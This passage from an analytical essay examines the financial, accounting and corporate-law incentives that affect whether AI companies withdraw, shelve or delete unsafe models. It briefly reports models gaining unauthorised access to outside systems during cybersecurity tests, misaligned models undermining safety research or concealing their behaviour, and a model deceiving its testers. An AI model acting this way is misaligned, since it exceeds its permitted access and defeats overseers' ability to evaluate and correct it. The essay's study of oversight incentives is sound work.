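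| Event | If sunk costs sway managers | If managers protect their reputations | If replacement cost is the reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad luck makes the training run more expensive | More reluctant to delete | Little change | No change |
| Retraining becomes cheaper | No change | Little change | Less reluctant |
| The board sees the test results directly | Little change | Less reluctant | No change |
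| A new chief executive takes over | Less reluctant | Less reluctant | No change |

The evidence from acquisitions fits the sunk cost explanation best. A chance rise in the stock market that increases the price of an acquisition is not evidence that the chief executive chose badly, and it does not make the purchased business harder to replace years later. Guenzel also found no sign that younger chief executives were more affected by the higher price. They should have been if the cause were blame from a board that thought in terms of sunk costs, because they have more of their careers ahead of them.

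The answer is less clear for drug development. Guenzel and Liu also found no difference by age, but the link with share-based wealth suggests that some chief executives feared how investors would react if they abandoned a drug. Unlike a market movement, a delayed trial can make a manager look slow or incompetent. Both motives are probably present, and a change of chief executive would weaken either one.

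Researchers could run the same tests on AI companies if the companies' decisions were on record. The most useful test would compare models whose training costs rose by accident, for example because chips failed, with similar models that cost what the company had planned. Until someone does this, we can only infer from other industries that the findings apply to AI companies.

### Who ordered the training run and who judges the tests

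At a very large AI company, the cost of training a model may have little influence on the decision. Guenzel measured costs relative to the size of the buyer, assuming that $10 million matters more to a small company than to a large one. For a company worth $500 billion, a $500 million training run is 0.1% of its value. If the effect grew in proportion to the cost, Guenzel's main estimates would imply less than a 1% change in the rate at which such a company gives up its models. For a company worth $5 billion, the same run would be 10% of its value, far larger than most of the price changes Guenzel studied. The effect there could be much larger, but its size is unknown.

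Personal responsibility may matter more than the amount spent. In both of Guenzel's studies, the effect was strongest when the same person was in charge at the start and at the end. Large AI companies can train and test a model within a year, so the executive who ordered the training run will normally still be there when the results come in. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei also helped found the companies they run, OpenAI and Anthropic. Waiting for a new chief executive would therefore help little, but the company could give the decision about an unsafe model to someone who did not approve its training.

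Who sees the test results also matters. If the team that built the model runs the tests and reports only a summary to the board, the team knows much more than the board, and the reputational motive for keeping the model is strong. Sending the full results to the board at the same time would weaken that motive, because keeping the model would no longer hide anything. It would do less to counter the sunk-cost motive, since directors who approved the budget may not want to see the money wasted either. An outside evaluator has neither motive, unless the company pays for the evaluation and can choose someone else next time.

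All these pressures are harder to counter with AI models because keeping a shelved model's weights costs almost nothing. Continuing with a drug or an unprofitable business uses up money, which eventually forces a decision. In Guenzel's data, the effect of sunk costs was about 6% at companies that were short of money and 13% at the others. With a shelved model, even a company that is short of money has little financial reason to decide whether to delete it. Shelving also spares managers from admitting that the training run was a waste, because the model might still be useful one day. Sunk costs are therefore more likely to prevent deletion than to prevent shelving.

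### Companies with one leading model

The closest match to the small drug firms is an AI start-up with one trained model, little revenue and a lot of money from investors. Giving up the model could mean closing the company, and the money lets the managers keep trying without asking investors for more. Based on Guedj and Scharfstein's evidence, this kind of company is the least likely to stop.

OpenAI and Anthropic resemble these firms only in part. Each depends heavily on a single family of models, and Anthropic's $131 billion makes it easy for its managers to persist. But each can return customers to an older model while it trains a new one, and its staff's skills are just as useful for the new model. A drug firm whose only candidate fails, by contrast, may need years to find another. OpenAI and Anthropic would be more like these firms if the fault were in a base model that all of the company's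 current products share, or if a rival were so far ahead that customers would not accept the older model.

Google's managers can still find it hard to abandon a model, even though the company's other large businesses give them less to lose. The companies in Guenzel and Liu's study had an average of 136 drug projects each, and late projects were still harder to drop. The effect was nearly the same among companies with more than ten projects. Managers with other projects don't fear being left with nothing, but they can still be reluctant to abandon one that someone senior has backed.

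Guedj and Scharfstein found that the small drug firms moved drugs on to the next phase about as often with a partner as alone. The firms had partners for 62.5% of their drugs, usually a big pharmaceutical company that helped pay for the trials. Many AI start-ups also have a large technology company as an investor or partner, and this may not stop them from persisting with a bad model.

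## What deleting a model does to the accounts

Under US accounting rules, a company usually charges most or all of the cost of training a model against profit during training. By the time the model fails a safety test, there is often too little book value left for deleting it to cause a large loss in the accounts. A large loss would give managers who don't want to admit that they wasted money one more reason to keep the unsafe model.

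### One model, two sets of accounts

A company that expenses a cost subtracts all of it from profit at once. If it capitalises the cost instead, it records an asset on its balance sheet and subtracts the amount from profit gradually over the years it expects to use the asset. Accountants call this gradual charge amortisation.

Suppose two companies each spend $1 billion training a model that they expect to use for three years. Both find a serious danger and delete their models after one year.

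| | Expensed at once | Capitalised over three years |
|---|---|---|
| Charged against profit before deletion | $1,000 million | $333 million |
| Book value after one year | $0 | $667 million |
| Charge caused by deletion | $0 | $667 million |
| Total charged | $1,000 million | $1,000 million |

The two companies have spent the same amount and lost the same model, and neither pays anything more when it deletes the weights. The second company's $667 million charge only brings forward expenses it would have recorded over the next two years if it had kept the model. But having to report the whole sum at once may embarrass the people who approved the training run.

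Many companies would fall between these two cases, like the one in the earlier example that had only $50 million of its $500 million training cost left on its books.

### Which US rule applies to a trained model

The United States has no separate accounting rule for AI. Companies account for AI software under the same rules as other software, and the rule that applies depends on what the software is for, according to *Software data costs* (2026), a guide from the accounting firm KPMG. These rules are numbered parts of the Accounting Standards Codification (ASC).

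ASC 730 requires companies to expense research and development costs as they arise, including the cost of software built only for their own research. A research model that never serves customers, like the one OpenAI quarantined in 2026, would therefore normally have no book value.

ASC 350-40 covers software for a company's internal use. This includes some of the best-known AI products, because customers send requests to them but never receive a copy. The company starts capitalising costs once management has approved and funded the project and it will probably finish the software and use it as intended. It stops capitalising them when the software is substantially complete and all the main testing is done.

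A 2025 amendment, ASU 2025-06, removes the requirement that the company also complete a preliminary stage of planning, but defines more strictly when completion is probable. The company must resolve any uncertainty about novel or unproven features through coding and testing before it can capitalise any costs. The amendment becomes compulsory for financial years that begin after 15 December 2027, though companies may adopt it earlier. A frontier training run seems to clearly involve such uncertainty, since the developer learns what the model can do only late in the process. A company that repeats a proven method with newer data has a weaker argument for expensing the cost, so book values could rise if training becomes more routine.

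Even then, the company could capitalise only direct costs. KPMG treats server depreciation and fees for rented computing as indirect costs unless the company dedicates the servers or rented computing to the project. A developer that uses one pool of chips for training, experiments and serving customers would generally have to expense the computing, but could still capitalise the pay of engineers working directly on the model.

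Safety testing normally takes place before the model is complete. If the tests convince the company that it will probably never use the model, it has to write down any costs it has capitalised, usually to zero. The failed test causes this charge even if the company keeps the weights, and deleting the model afterwards doesn't add to it. Trying to repair the model usually reduces profit immediately too, because the company can capitalise further training only if it enables the software to perform additional tasks. Teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests doesn't do that.

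ASC 985-20 applies when customers receive their own copy of the software, such as a model licensed to run on their own machines. The company expenses all development costs until it establishes that the product is technically feasible. From then until release, it capitalises the costs of producing the finished version, including a share of general computing costs, as long as it expects to recover them from sales. KPMG notes that some companies establish feasibility so late that they capitalise little or nothing. This is likely with a large AI model, because the company spends most of the money before it has a model that works.

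### The international rule

Most countries outside the United States use international accounting standards. One of these, IAS 38, requires a company to expense research costs but capitalise development costs once it meets six conditions. The company must show that finishing the product is technically feasible, that it intends to finish it, that it can use or sell it, that the product will probably bring in money, that it has the resources to complete the work, and that it can measure the cost reliably.

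A company that meets all six IAS 38 criteria must capitalise the cost, but in practice it has considerable influence over when it meets them. If managers conclude that a model was not technically feasible until the final tests, they will have expensed nearly everything by then, and IAS 38 does not let them capitalise those costs later. If they decide that a familiar training method was feasible from the start, they could capitalise much of the cost of the final training run.

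The international standards also let a company reverse a write-down of such an asset if its value recovers, whereas US rules forbid this for an asset that the company still holds for use. Under the international standards, a company that had written down a shelved model could therefore record a gain if someone repaired it. Deleting the model would rule out this gain, but that matters much less than the lost sales.

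### Models and data that a company has bought

Purchased models are more likely to have a large book value. A company that buys a whole business records the acquired technology at an estimated market value, even if the seller expensed all the development costs. SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the company obtained an option to buy Cursor, which makes software for programmers, for $60 billion in shares. A purchase on those terms would put Cursor's technology on SpaceX's balance sheet. If a single model accounted for much of that technology's value, deleting the model could cause a write-down of billions of dollars.

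SpaceX's takeover of xAI, the developer of the Grok models, in February 2026 did not turn Grok's past training costs into a new asset. Elon Musk controlled both companies, and when companies under the same control combine, their assets keep their old book values.

Licensed training data can also have a book value. KPMG explains that if a company can use the data for several models, it records the licence as a separate asset and amortises it over the data's useful life. The licence then stays on the books when the company deletes one of the models. If the company licensed the data for a single project and cannot use it for anything else, it expenses the data under the research rules.

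### What AI companies report

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) appeared on 26 October. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the company made capital investments of only $482 million in the first half of the year. It spent $9.74 billion on research and development over the same six months, according to the R&D World figure cited earlier. Companies usually count capitalised software as capital investment. If Anthropic did so, it could have capitalised at most about 5% of its research costs, even if it had spent nothing on equipment. The true share must be lower, and may be zero.

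Most of the money therefore reduced Anthropic's profit as the company spent it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives the computing charge for the first half of 2026, which overlaps with the research total and also covers answering customers' requests. Anthropic had an operating loss of more than $8 billion in 2025, according to Almazora's *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (2026). Investors have already seen the cost of its existing models in results like these.

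SpaceX reports that its AI division, which includes both Grok and the social network X, charged $5.06 billion of research and development against profit in 2025, up from $1.18 billion in 2024. The 2025 figure is about ten times Epoch AI's estimate of the cost of the Grok 4 training run. Meanwhile, the book value of the whole group's intangible assets (such as software, brands and patents, but excluding goodwill) fell from $2.2 billion to $1.5 billion. That value would probably have risen if SpaceX had capitalised much of Grok's training cost there. This isn't conclusive, because some companies record capitalised software with their equipment.

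The same accounts include a $3.8 billion write-down of intangible assets in the AI division in 2023. This almost certainly concerned X, which Musk had bought in 2022, rather than an abandoned model. The division spent only $186 million on research in 2023 and earned most of its revenue from advertising.

SpaceX records its reusable Falcon 9 boosters as assets, so it had to take a write-down when one suffered a fault after landing in 2025. But it expenses most of the cost of Starship, its new rocket, during development. Abandoning a Starship design could therefore cause a smaller charge than damage to a booster, even if the design had cost far more.

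International accounting standards require companies to capitalise some development costs. The Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax used these standards in the prospectuses for their Hong Kong listings, but still charged most of their research and development spending against profit immediately. In 2024, Zhipu expensed about 2.2 billion yuan, seven times its revenue, and MiniMax expensed about $189 million, six times its revenue.

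### Chips and contracts remain

An AI company's most expensive assets are often its chips and data centres, which can run any model. SpaceX's servers and networking equipment had cost $22.7 billion by the end of 2025. If it deleted a version of Grok, it could use the same machines to train the next one or rent them out, as it already does with spare capacity. Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing.

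Under US accounting rules, a company deciding whether to write down its computing equipment tests it together with the other assets that help produce the same income. Deleting one of several models is unlikely to reduce that income below the equipment's book value. Deletion could do so at a start-up that used all its chips for its only model, if nobody else wanted to rent them.

Many companies rent most of their computing instead, and deleting a model does not cancel the contracts. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) puts Anthropic's commitments at $542 billion to $567 billion, Tully counts $630 billion in seven contracts, and Mowshowitz estimates a total of roughly $800 billion. For the decision about an unsafe model, the total matters less than how much of it the company could avoid paying. Tully reports that Anthropic cannot cancel 70% of the $630 billion,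 or $441 billion, and must pay it even if it doesn't use the computing.

Some of the agreements are much more flexible. Either side could end the May agreement with SpaceX on 90 days' notice, so Anthropic would pay about $3.75 billion more, at the full monthly rate, after giving notice. Later agreements between the two companies may have different terms. Forlini values all their deals from May to October at up to $120.5 billion.

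Anthropic's accounts show roughly what withdrawing a popular model could cost while these payments continue. The company had revenue of $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on computing. If withdrawing a model cost it a quarter of its sales for one month, it would lose about $970 million in revenue. Without savings elsewhere, that loss would cut its $1.62 billion adjusted operating profit for the first half of the year by 60%. The company could reduce the damage by using the idle chips for research or moving customers to another model.

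These costs discourage a company from withdrawing a model, but not from deleting its weights afterwards, because the computing bill is the same whether the company shelves the model or deletes it.

### Tax hardly matters

American companies can once again deduct the cost of domestic research, including software development, in the year they spend the money. They must spread the deduction for research abroad over 15 years, and abandoning the project does not let them claim the rest sooner. At the end of 2025, SpaceX recorded $4.1 billion of expected tax savings from research costs it had not yet deducted. Deleting a model would not bring those savings forward, so a company has no tax reason to delete a model it trained itself. It also would not lose past deductions by deleting one.

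### Whether managers avoid write-downs

When a model does have a large book value, the prospect of a write-down may influence the people in charge. Nicholas Seybert's 2010 paper, *R&D Capitalization and Reputation-Driven Real Earnings Management*, reports an experiment in which participants acted as managers and decided whether to continue a research project that was going badly. Participants responsible for starting the project were more likely to keep investing in it if the company had capitalised its costs than if it had expensed them. Seybert attributes this to the visible charge that follows when a capitalised project is abandoned, which managers expect to damage their reputations.

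The accounting treatment didn't change the money already spent or the project's prospects, so it should not have affected the decision. The experiment is useful because it separates the fear of a write-down from the general reluctance to waste money. But it was hypothetical, and real managers have to answer to boards and auditors.

Managers can hold on to a project even when it has little book value to write down. Drug companies, for example, normally expense the cost of clinical trials under US rules, yet Guenzel and Liu found that they were slower to drop drugs whose trials had run late. Book value may have mattered more in the acquisitions Guenzel studied, because a buyer who pays more for a business has to record a larger loss if it later sells the business cheaply.

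Managers seem to postpone write-downs when they can. Much of the evidence concerns goodwill, the part of an acquisition's price that exceeds the value of the assets the buyer can identify. Carla Hayn and Patricia Hughes (2006) found that companies wrote off goodwill an average of three to four years after it lost its value. Karthik Ramanna and Ross Watts (2012) studied companies whose book value had exceeded their stock-market value for two years, a sign that their goodwill was worth less than its recorded value. About seven in ten did not write it down. John Strong and John Meyer (1987) found that a change in senior management was the most important predictor of a write-down, perhaps because new managers can blame the loss on their predecessors.

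The book value of goodwill is easier to defend than that of a deleted model, because nobody can observe goodwill's value directly. Once a company has destroyed every copy of a model, its auditors will not accept that the model still has value. Shelving leaves more room for argument, because US rules do not treat an asset that is only temporarily out of use as abandoned. Managers who expect to repair a shelved model may be able to avoid an immediate write-down, but they would still have to show that future income from the model, or from the group of assets it belongs to, was likely to cover its book value. Managers who wanted to avoid a charge would therefore have a reason to shelve a capitalised model rather than delete it, and to be optimistic about repairing it.

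Investors may care less about the charge than managers fear. Anthropic reported a loss of $80 billion for the first half of 2026, nearly all of it from a change in the value of notes that investors could convert into shares. Tully still described the company's underlying performance as excellent and reported that the market was expected to value it at $1.8 trillion to $2 trillion. The $667 million charge in the example would be less than 1% of that loss. The comparison somewhat understates how much a write-down would worry investors, because the notes became a larger liability when Anthropic's own value rose, whereas a write-down signals bad news. But much of the bad news would be that the company could no longer sell the model, which would matter to investors even if the model's book value were zero.

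## What a company owes investors, partners and creditors

A shareholder who loses money because directors deleted a valuable model can sue them. In Delaware, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company are incorporated, the suit would very probably fail. Judges there let directors make expensive decisions, even bad ones, but have been harder on directors who ignored a danger that could kill people.

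### Whether directors may destroy a valuable model

Under Delaware's business judgment rule, a court presumes that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed that their decision was good for the company. A shareholder must overcome that presumption before a judge will examine the decision itself, for instance by showing that a director stood to gain personally. Otherwise the shareholder must prove waste, meaning that no sensible businessperson could have thought the company got anything worthwhile for what it gave up. Deleting a dangerous model spares the company the lawsuits and lost business that a theft or accident would bring, so a claim of waste would rarely succeed.

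Directors can still face legal trouble for deciding carelessly. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), Delaware's Supreme Court ruled against directors who had approved the sale of their company after a two-hour meeting without seeing a proper valuation. Delaware then allowed companies to exempt directors from damages for mere carelessness, and most large companies have done so. Even so, before deleting a model, a board should read the test results, ask what a repair might cost and record its reasons. The most plausible complaint would be that the directors never considered quarantine, which might have removed most of the danger while preserving the model's option value.

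An ordinary company's directors also have to connect the decision to the company's own interests. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), a Delaware judge held that the controlling owners of Craigslist, a for-profit company, could not defend a measure against a minority shareholder by citing a mission that openly put the community ahead of shareholders' financial interests. In the earlier worked example, the company gained an expected $230 million by keeping its model in cheap storage, while society lost $270 million. If directors recorded that calculation and deleted the model purely to benefit strangers, a shareholder could argue that they had neglected the company's interests. Directors could avoid this fairly easily, because nobody can measure the chance of a disaster precisely and they could honestly say they feared for the company.

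Directors have much less freedom when they sell the whole company for cash, because they must then seek the best price. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis says that when Elon Musk bought Twitter, its directors would have breached their duties by refusing such a high offer, even if they had thought him the wrong person to own it. A buyer of an AI company also gets its model weights, including those of any shelved model.

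Directors may also have to keep a model as evidence. A court can penalise the company for deleting a model if they expect a lawsuit over it, and deleting one to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime. The company could instead quarantine the model until the case ends.

### What changes in a public benefit corporation

OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must consider more than profit. Anthropic states on the cover of its prospectus that its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and a stated public benefit. That benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Directors of a public benefit corporation can openly count harm to other people (H in the earlier formulas) when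 deciding whether to delete a model.

Delaware law also protects how directors strike the balance. If they have informed themselves and have no personal interest in the outcome, a court will accept any decision that a person of sound judgment could approve. This protection applies equally whether the board keeps a dangerous model or deletes it. Members of the public cannot sue to enforce the balance, even if a model badly hurts them. Only shareholders can, and at a listed company they must hold at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

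These companies may therefore choose to be cautious but are not required to. ABC News reports that experts think Anthropic has wide leeway to decide how to measure whether it is benefiting society. Past experience also offers little guidance, because the other listed public benefit corporations, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker, are far smaller.

### When ignoring a danger breaks the law

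In 2015 listeria in ice cream made by Blue Bell, a company incorporated in Delaware, killed three people. Blue Bell recalled all its products and ran so short of cash that it had to accept an investment that diluted its existing shareholders. One of them sued, alleging that the board had no committee or reporting system for food safety, although managers had received repeated warnings. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court let the case go ahead. It held that directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system for monitoring the company's most critical risks, which for an ice cream maker clearly include food safety.

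A Delaware judge applied the same reasoning to Boeing in 2021, after two crashes of its 737 MAX killed 346 people. Shareholders alleged that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, and that after the first crash it accepted management's assurances that the plane was safe. The judge refused to dismiss the main claims, and the directors settled for $237.5 million without admitting wrongdoing. Boeing also agreed to add a director with experience in aviation safety and to appoint an ombudsperson to hear employees' safety concerns.

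Model safety is about as central to an AI developer as food safety is to an ice cream maker. A board that never asked for safety test results, or let managers keep them to themselves, would be in a similar position to Blue Bell's board. A 2023 ruling about McDonald's extended the duty to senior executives within their own areas, so a head of safety who hid a failed test could also be liable.

The duty is still narrow. A shareholder has to show bad faith, which is much harder than showing bad judgment, and Delaware courts usually dismiss claims that directors merely took too large a business risk. Directors who discuss an alarming report at length and then approve the release are probably safe from liability unless they knowingly break the law. The duty also protects the company rather than the victims. The directors' insurers paid the $237.5 million to Boeing. In terms of the earlier formulas,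 the courts penalise directors for neglecting L, the company's own loss, and H matters only where it becomes part of L.

Listed companies must also avoid misleading their investors. In 2022 Boeing paid $200 million to settle a charge by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock-market regulator, that it had misled investors about the 737 MAX's safety. An AI company that played down a failed safety test to protect its share price could face a similar charge. Both rules make it riskier for managers to hide the reasons for deleting a model, though neither requires the company to delete it.

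### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's prospectus contains many warnings of this kind. Its risk section runs to almost 70,000 words, compared with about 15,600 in Meta's (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). The company acknowledges that its success depends largely on having the best models and that their capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. It also discloses that four of its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests.

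The warnings also cover models Anthropic uses internally. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Claude models write a growing share of the company's code and increasingly carry out its research, including safety research. Anthropic warns that a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, could undermine this work or introduce weaknesses into future models. It adds that its ability to measure alignment "may decline" as models get better at concealing their behaviour.

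Companies have a legal reason to list every danger they can think of, because investors who were warned will find it harder to sue. The warnings in Anthropic's prospectus are therefore weak evidence of what it would do with a dangerous model. They do make a delay easier to defend, because shareholders were told that the company might put safety ahead of sales. Mowshowitz notes that the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and treats most alignment problems as ordinary engineering problems.

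### Who could overrule Anthropic's managers

At most companies, unhappy shareholders can vote to replace the directors. Anthropic has divided its shares into classes that make this almost impossible.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors | One per share | Yes |
| N | Business partners | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| F (a single share) | The seven founders' joint company | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
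| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The founders and employees also own other shares that have financial value. The trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, and Anthropic describes them as experts in areas such as AI safety and national security. If the trustees thought the managers were about to release a dangerous model, they could replace most of the board, but they could not order the managers to stop. Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that Anthropic's prospectus gives the trust no authority over daily management or strategy.

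Mowshowitz concludes that the founders, with the employees' support, can overrule the trust, which will run the company only once enough founders have left. If that is right, the people best able to overrule the financially disinterested trustees have a lot of money in the company. Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks well suited to corporate governance rather than to AI safety.

Public investors have very little formal power over a decision to withhold or delete a model. According to Popular AI, if a majority of the founders cannot agree on how to use their special share, its votes generally follow those of the Class A shareholders. A dispute among the founders over a dangerous model could therefore give public investors more influence while the company is deciding what to do with it.

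### What OpenAI agreed with Delaware

OpenAI's safeguards are more direct. In October 2025, OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, who oversees charities there and could have challenged the plan, agreed not to object on several conditions. One requires the company's directors to consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and security. The profit a model might earn should therefore play no part in their decision to delete or shelve it if it is unsafe, whereas Anthropic's directors still have to weigh that profit.

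The foundation also has a Safety and Security Committee, which can require the company to reduce a risk and can halt a model's release even when OpenAI's own safety rules would allow it. The committee's chair, Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Zico Kolter, was not to sit on the operating company's board but could attend its meetings.

This arrangement looks stronger than Anthropic's trust because the committee can act on a particular model without replacing anyone. But most of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when the agreement took effect, and the foundation owned about 26% of the company, so it had a lot to gain from successful models. The announced terms cover releases and safety measures but do not specifically mention deleting weights. The committee might be able to demand deletion to reduce a risk, but its power to do so is much less clear than its power to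 stop a release.

OpenAI's experience also shows that a board with formal control may be unable to enforce its decisions. In November 2023, the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, as it had the legal right to do. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered them jobs. At the time, employees were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. Within five days the board agreed to take Altman back, and most of its members left. Money was not the employees' only motive, since many were loyal to Altman and the board had hardly explained its decision. But a committee that ordered OpenAI to give up its best model would still have to consider how these employees might respond.

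### Share prices and staff shares

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Constantin (2026) writes in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* that they opened at $111.50, 34% above the offer price, and that the company was briefly worth more than $2 trillion. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the listing raised a record $81.3 billion.

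For a company this large, investors' reaction to a model's withdrawal can cost far more than the model. Mowshowitz reports that before the listing, Anthropic's value in prediction markets fell by about 4% after the disappointing third-quarter results. A 4% fall from $2 trillion is $80 billion, about 160 times the estimated cost of training Grok 4. Investors could easily react as strongly if they took the withdrawal of a flagship model as a sign that Anthropic was falling behind.

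Employees would bear part of the loss. *'An important barometer for investors' AI appetite'* (Dina, 2026) reports that they could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading. Someone who owned 10,000 shares and sold 1,000 at the opening price would still have had about $1 million in the company, and would lose $100,000 if the price fell by a tenth. Researchers who run safety tests often own shares too. ABC News reports that the founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. That pledge reduces what they would personally lose if the price fell, but gives them a charitable reason to care about the price.

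Concern about its share price discourages a company more from withdrawing a model than from deleting it afterwards. Investors account for most of the lost sales when they learn that the model has been withdrawn. They may take a later deletion as a sign that the company no longer expects to repair the model, but this matters little if the model was going out of date anyway.

Not every investor wants the company to maximise profit. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might value Anthropic's shares less because it is a public benefit corporation. The first day's trading gave little sign of this, though investors may have assumed that safety would not cost the company much.

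### Fear of falling behind

Anthropic does not intend to slow down much unless its competitors do. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay its chief executive, Amodei, published in September, proposes three steps to slow the improvement of AI models. Anthropic immediately committed to the first, which is to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. The second, common safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, requires the other leading companies in democratic countries to take part. The third requires agreement with authoritarian governments. Mowshowitz draws the same conclusion about Anthropic's intentions from the prospectus. Anthropic has already dropped an earlier commitment to pause on its own if its safety measures fell behind.

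The fear of stopping alone is reasonable, because a company that does so loses customers, and the world may be no safer if its rivals carry on. Amodei adds that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back products.

But the argument applies much better to a general slowdown than to one dangerous model. If a company finds that its model deceives its testers, deleting that model removes a danger that rivals' models may not have, and the company can keep developing others. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 without waiting for its competitors.

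In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a large part of its lead for its mission, and that it would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. That is a much higher threshold than finding one unsafe model. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives encourage a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic is currently winning that race and questions whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself.

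### Whether restraint attracts customers

The opposing argument is that caution is good for business. Amodei says many of Anthropic's hires chose it because of some responsible practice. Amodei asked them to explain this to the companies they had turned down, and found that other companies then became much more interested in the practice. Customers sometimes have a similar influence. If the argument is right, a company that gave up a dangerous model would recover part of the loss by attracting better staff and more loyal customers.

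This is probably true of faults that hurt the customer. A bank does not want a model that leaks its records or ignores instructions, and may pay more for one it can trust. The incentive is much weaker when the model endangers other people. A model that could help someone design a biological weapon may be reliable at writing software, and a customer who uses it only for that gains nothing if the company withdraws it.

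Amodei has an obvious interest in making the argument, and other evidence is mixed. Anthropic had a weak third quarter despite its reputation for safety. In the ABC News report, the political scientist Sarah Kreps asks whether American companies will loosen their safeguards as they compete with open-source Chinese models that answer almost any question.

A company that restricts how its models are used can also lose government business. Anthropic refused to let the American military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk. According to Nolan, Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could lead other customers to delay or avoid buying its products. Refusing to sell a model for certain uses is different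 from withdrawing an unsafe one, but both disappoint customers who wanted the product.

### Copies that partners hold

A company alone may not be able to delete a model if its partners have rights to it. Under the agreement OpenAI and Microsoft announced in October 2025, Microsoft can use OpenAI's models and products until 2032. Its separate rights to OpenAI's research were to last until 2030 at the latest, and included models meant only for research or internal use. Microsoft doesn't necessarily hold a copy of every model it is licensed to use, but if it holds one, that model would still exist after OpenAI erased its own copies.

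The companies' announcement referred to "appropriate safety guardrails" for the most advanced models, but gave OpenAI no explicit right to make Microsoft delete one. Microsoft might well agree to delete a model that OpenAI found dangerous, since Microsoft would also be liable for an accident. It would be safer to settle this in the contract, before either company knows which model is involved or what it is worth.

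Cloud companies that sell access to other developers' models can also hold copies of them. Amazon sells Claude and other models through its Bedrock service. According to Bedrock's documentation, Amazon copies each developer's software into accounts that the developer cannot enter. This protects customers' data from the developer, but a developer who wants every copy deleted has to rely on Amazon to do it and to confirm that it has.

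Customers usually have a right to notice before a model is retired. Anthropic promises developers at least 60 days, while Bedrock normally gives six months. Those periods would be far too long for a dangerous model, but suppliers' contracts commonly let them suspend service immediately for security or legal reasons. The notice promises concern access to the model, so a company can keep them and still delete the weights when the notice period ends.

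Lenders can have more say in these decisions. A lender that accepts a company's intellectual property as security for a loan usually forbids the company to dispose of it without permission, and deleting the main model could breach that condition. According to Mills, Anthropic warns that failing to meet some of its obligations could put it in default on other agreements. It might then have to repay debts early and could lose access to computing. A company with $131 billion on hand is far from defaulting, but losing one model's income could be enough to put a smaller developer in default.

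### When the company runs out of money

Directors of an insolvent company have to consider its creditors, who will now bear any further loss. Delaware law allows those creditors to sue on the company's behalf if directors breach their duties, though the business judgment rule still applies. Once the company files for US Chapter 11 bankruptcy, its managers must try to preserve and increase the value of its assets. They need the court's approval for any major step outside ordinary business, and deleting a model that someone would pay for is surely such a step. The creditors could object, and the judge would want to know why they should receive less.

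Whoever manages a bankrupt company's property can ask permission to abandon anything that is worthless or costs more than it brings in, but an abandoned model still exists. The US Supreme Court limited this power in *Midlantic National Bank v. New Jersey* (1986), which concerned a bankrupt company's store of contaminated oil. The Court ruled that a bankruptcy trustee may not abandon property in violation of a state law that protects the public from an identified hazard. The same principle might apply to a dangerous model, but only if a state had a law about storing one.

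Character.AI, which lets users chat with invented characters, recently went through such a sale. It announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. It had faced lawsuits over the deaths of underage users. The assets a buyer might want included its users' conversations, many of them intimate. In November, TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* described the objections to selling them.

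The auction ended in early December with a winning bid of more than $32 million, about 3% of the company's former valuation. According to Character.AI's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, the buyer gets the platform and will keep the service running. The buyer also gets users' data, except for the accounts and data of people under 18. The court still has to approve the sale.

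It is unclear whether the sale includes weights that Character.AI trained itself. The service needs a model to run, but that could be another developer's, since Character.AI said in 2024 that it would rely more on outside models. That year it also licensed its own model technology to Google in a deal reportedly worth $2.7 billion. Even if Character.AI had deleted its models before the auction, Google might still have had copies.

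The attorneys general could cite privacy law and Character.AI's promises to its users. A state that wanted to keep a dangerous model out of a bankruptcy sale would have a weaker legal case unless its laws already restricted who may hold such a model. It would also have to act quickly, because the engineers who guard the weights may leave when the company can no longer pay them.

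## What insurance pays when a model is withdrawn

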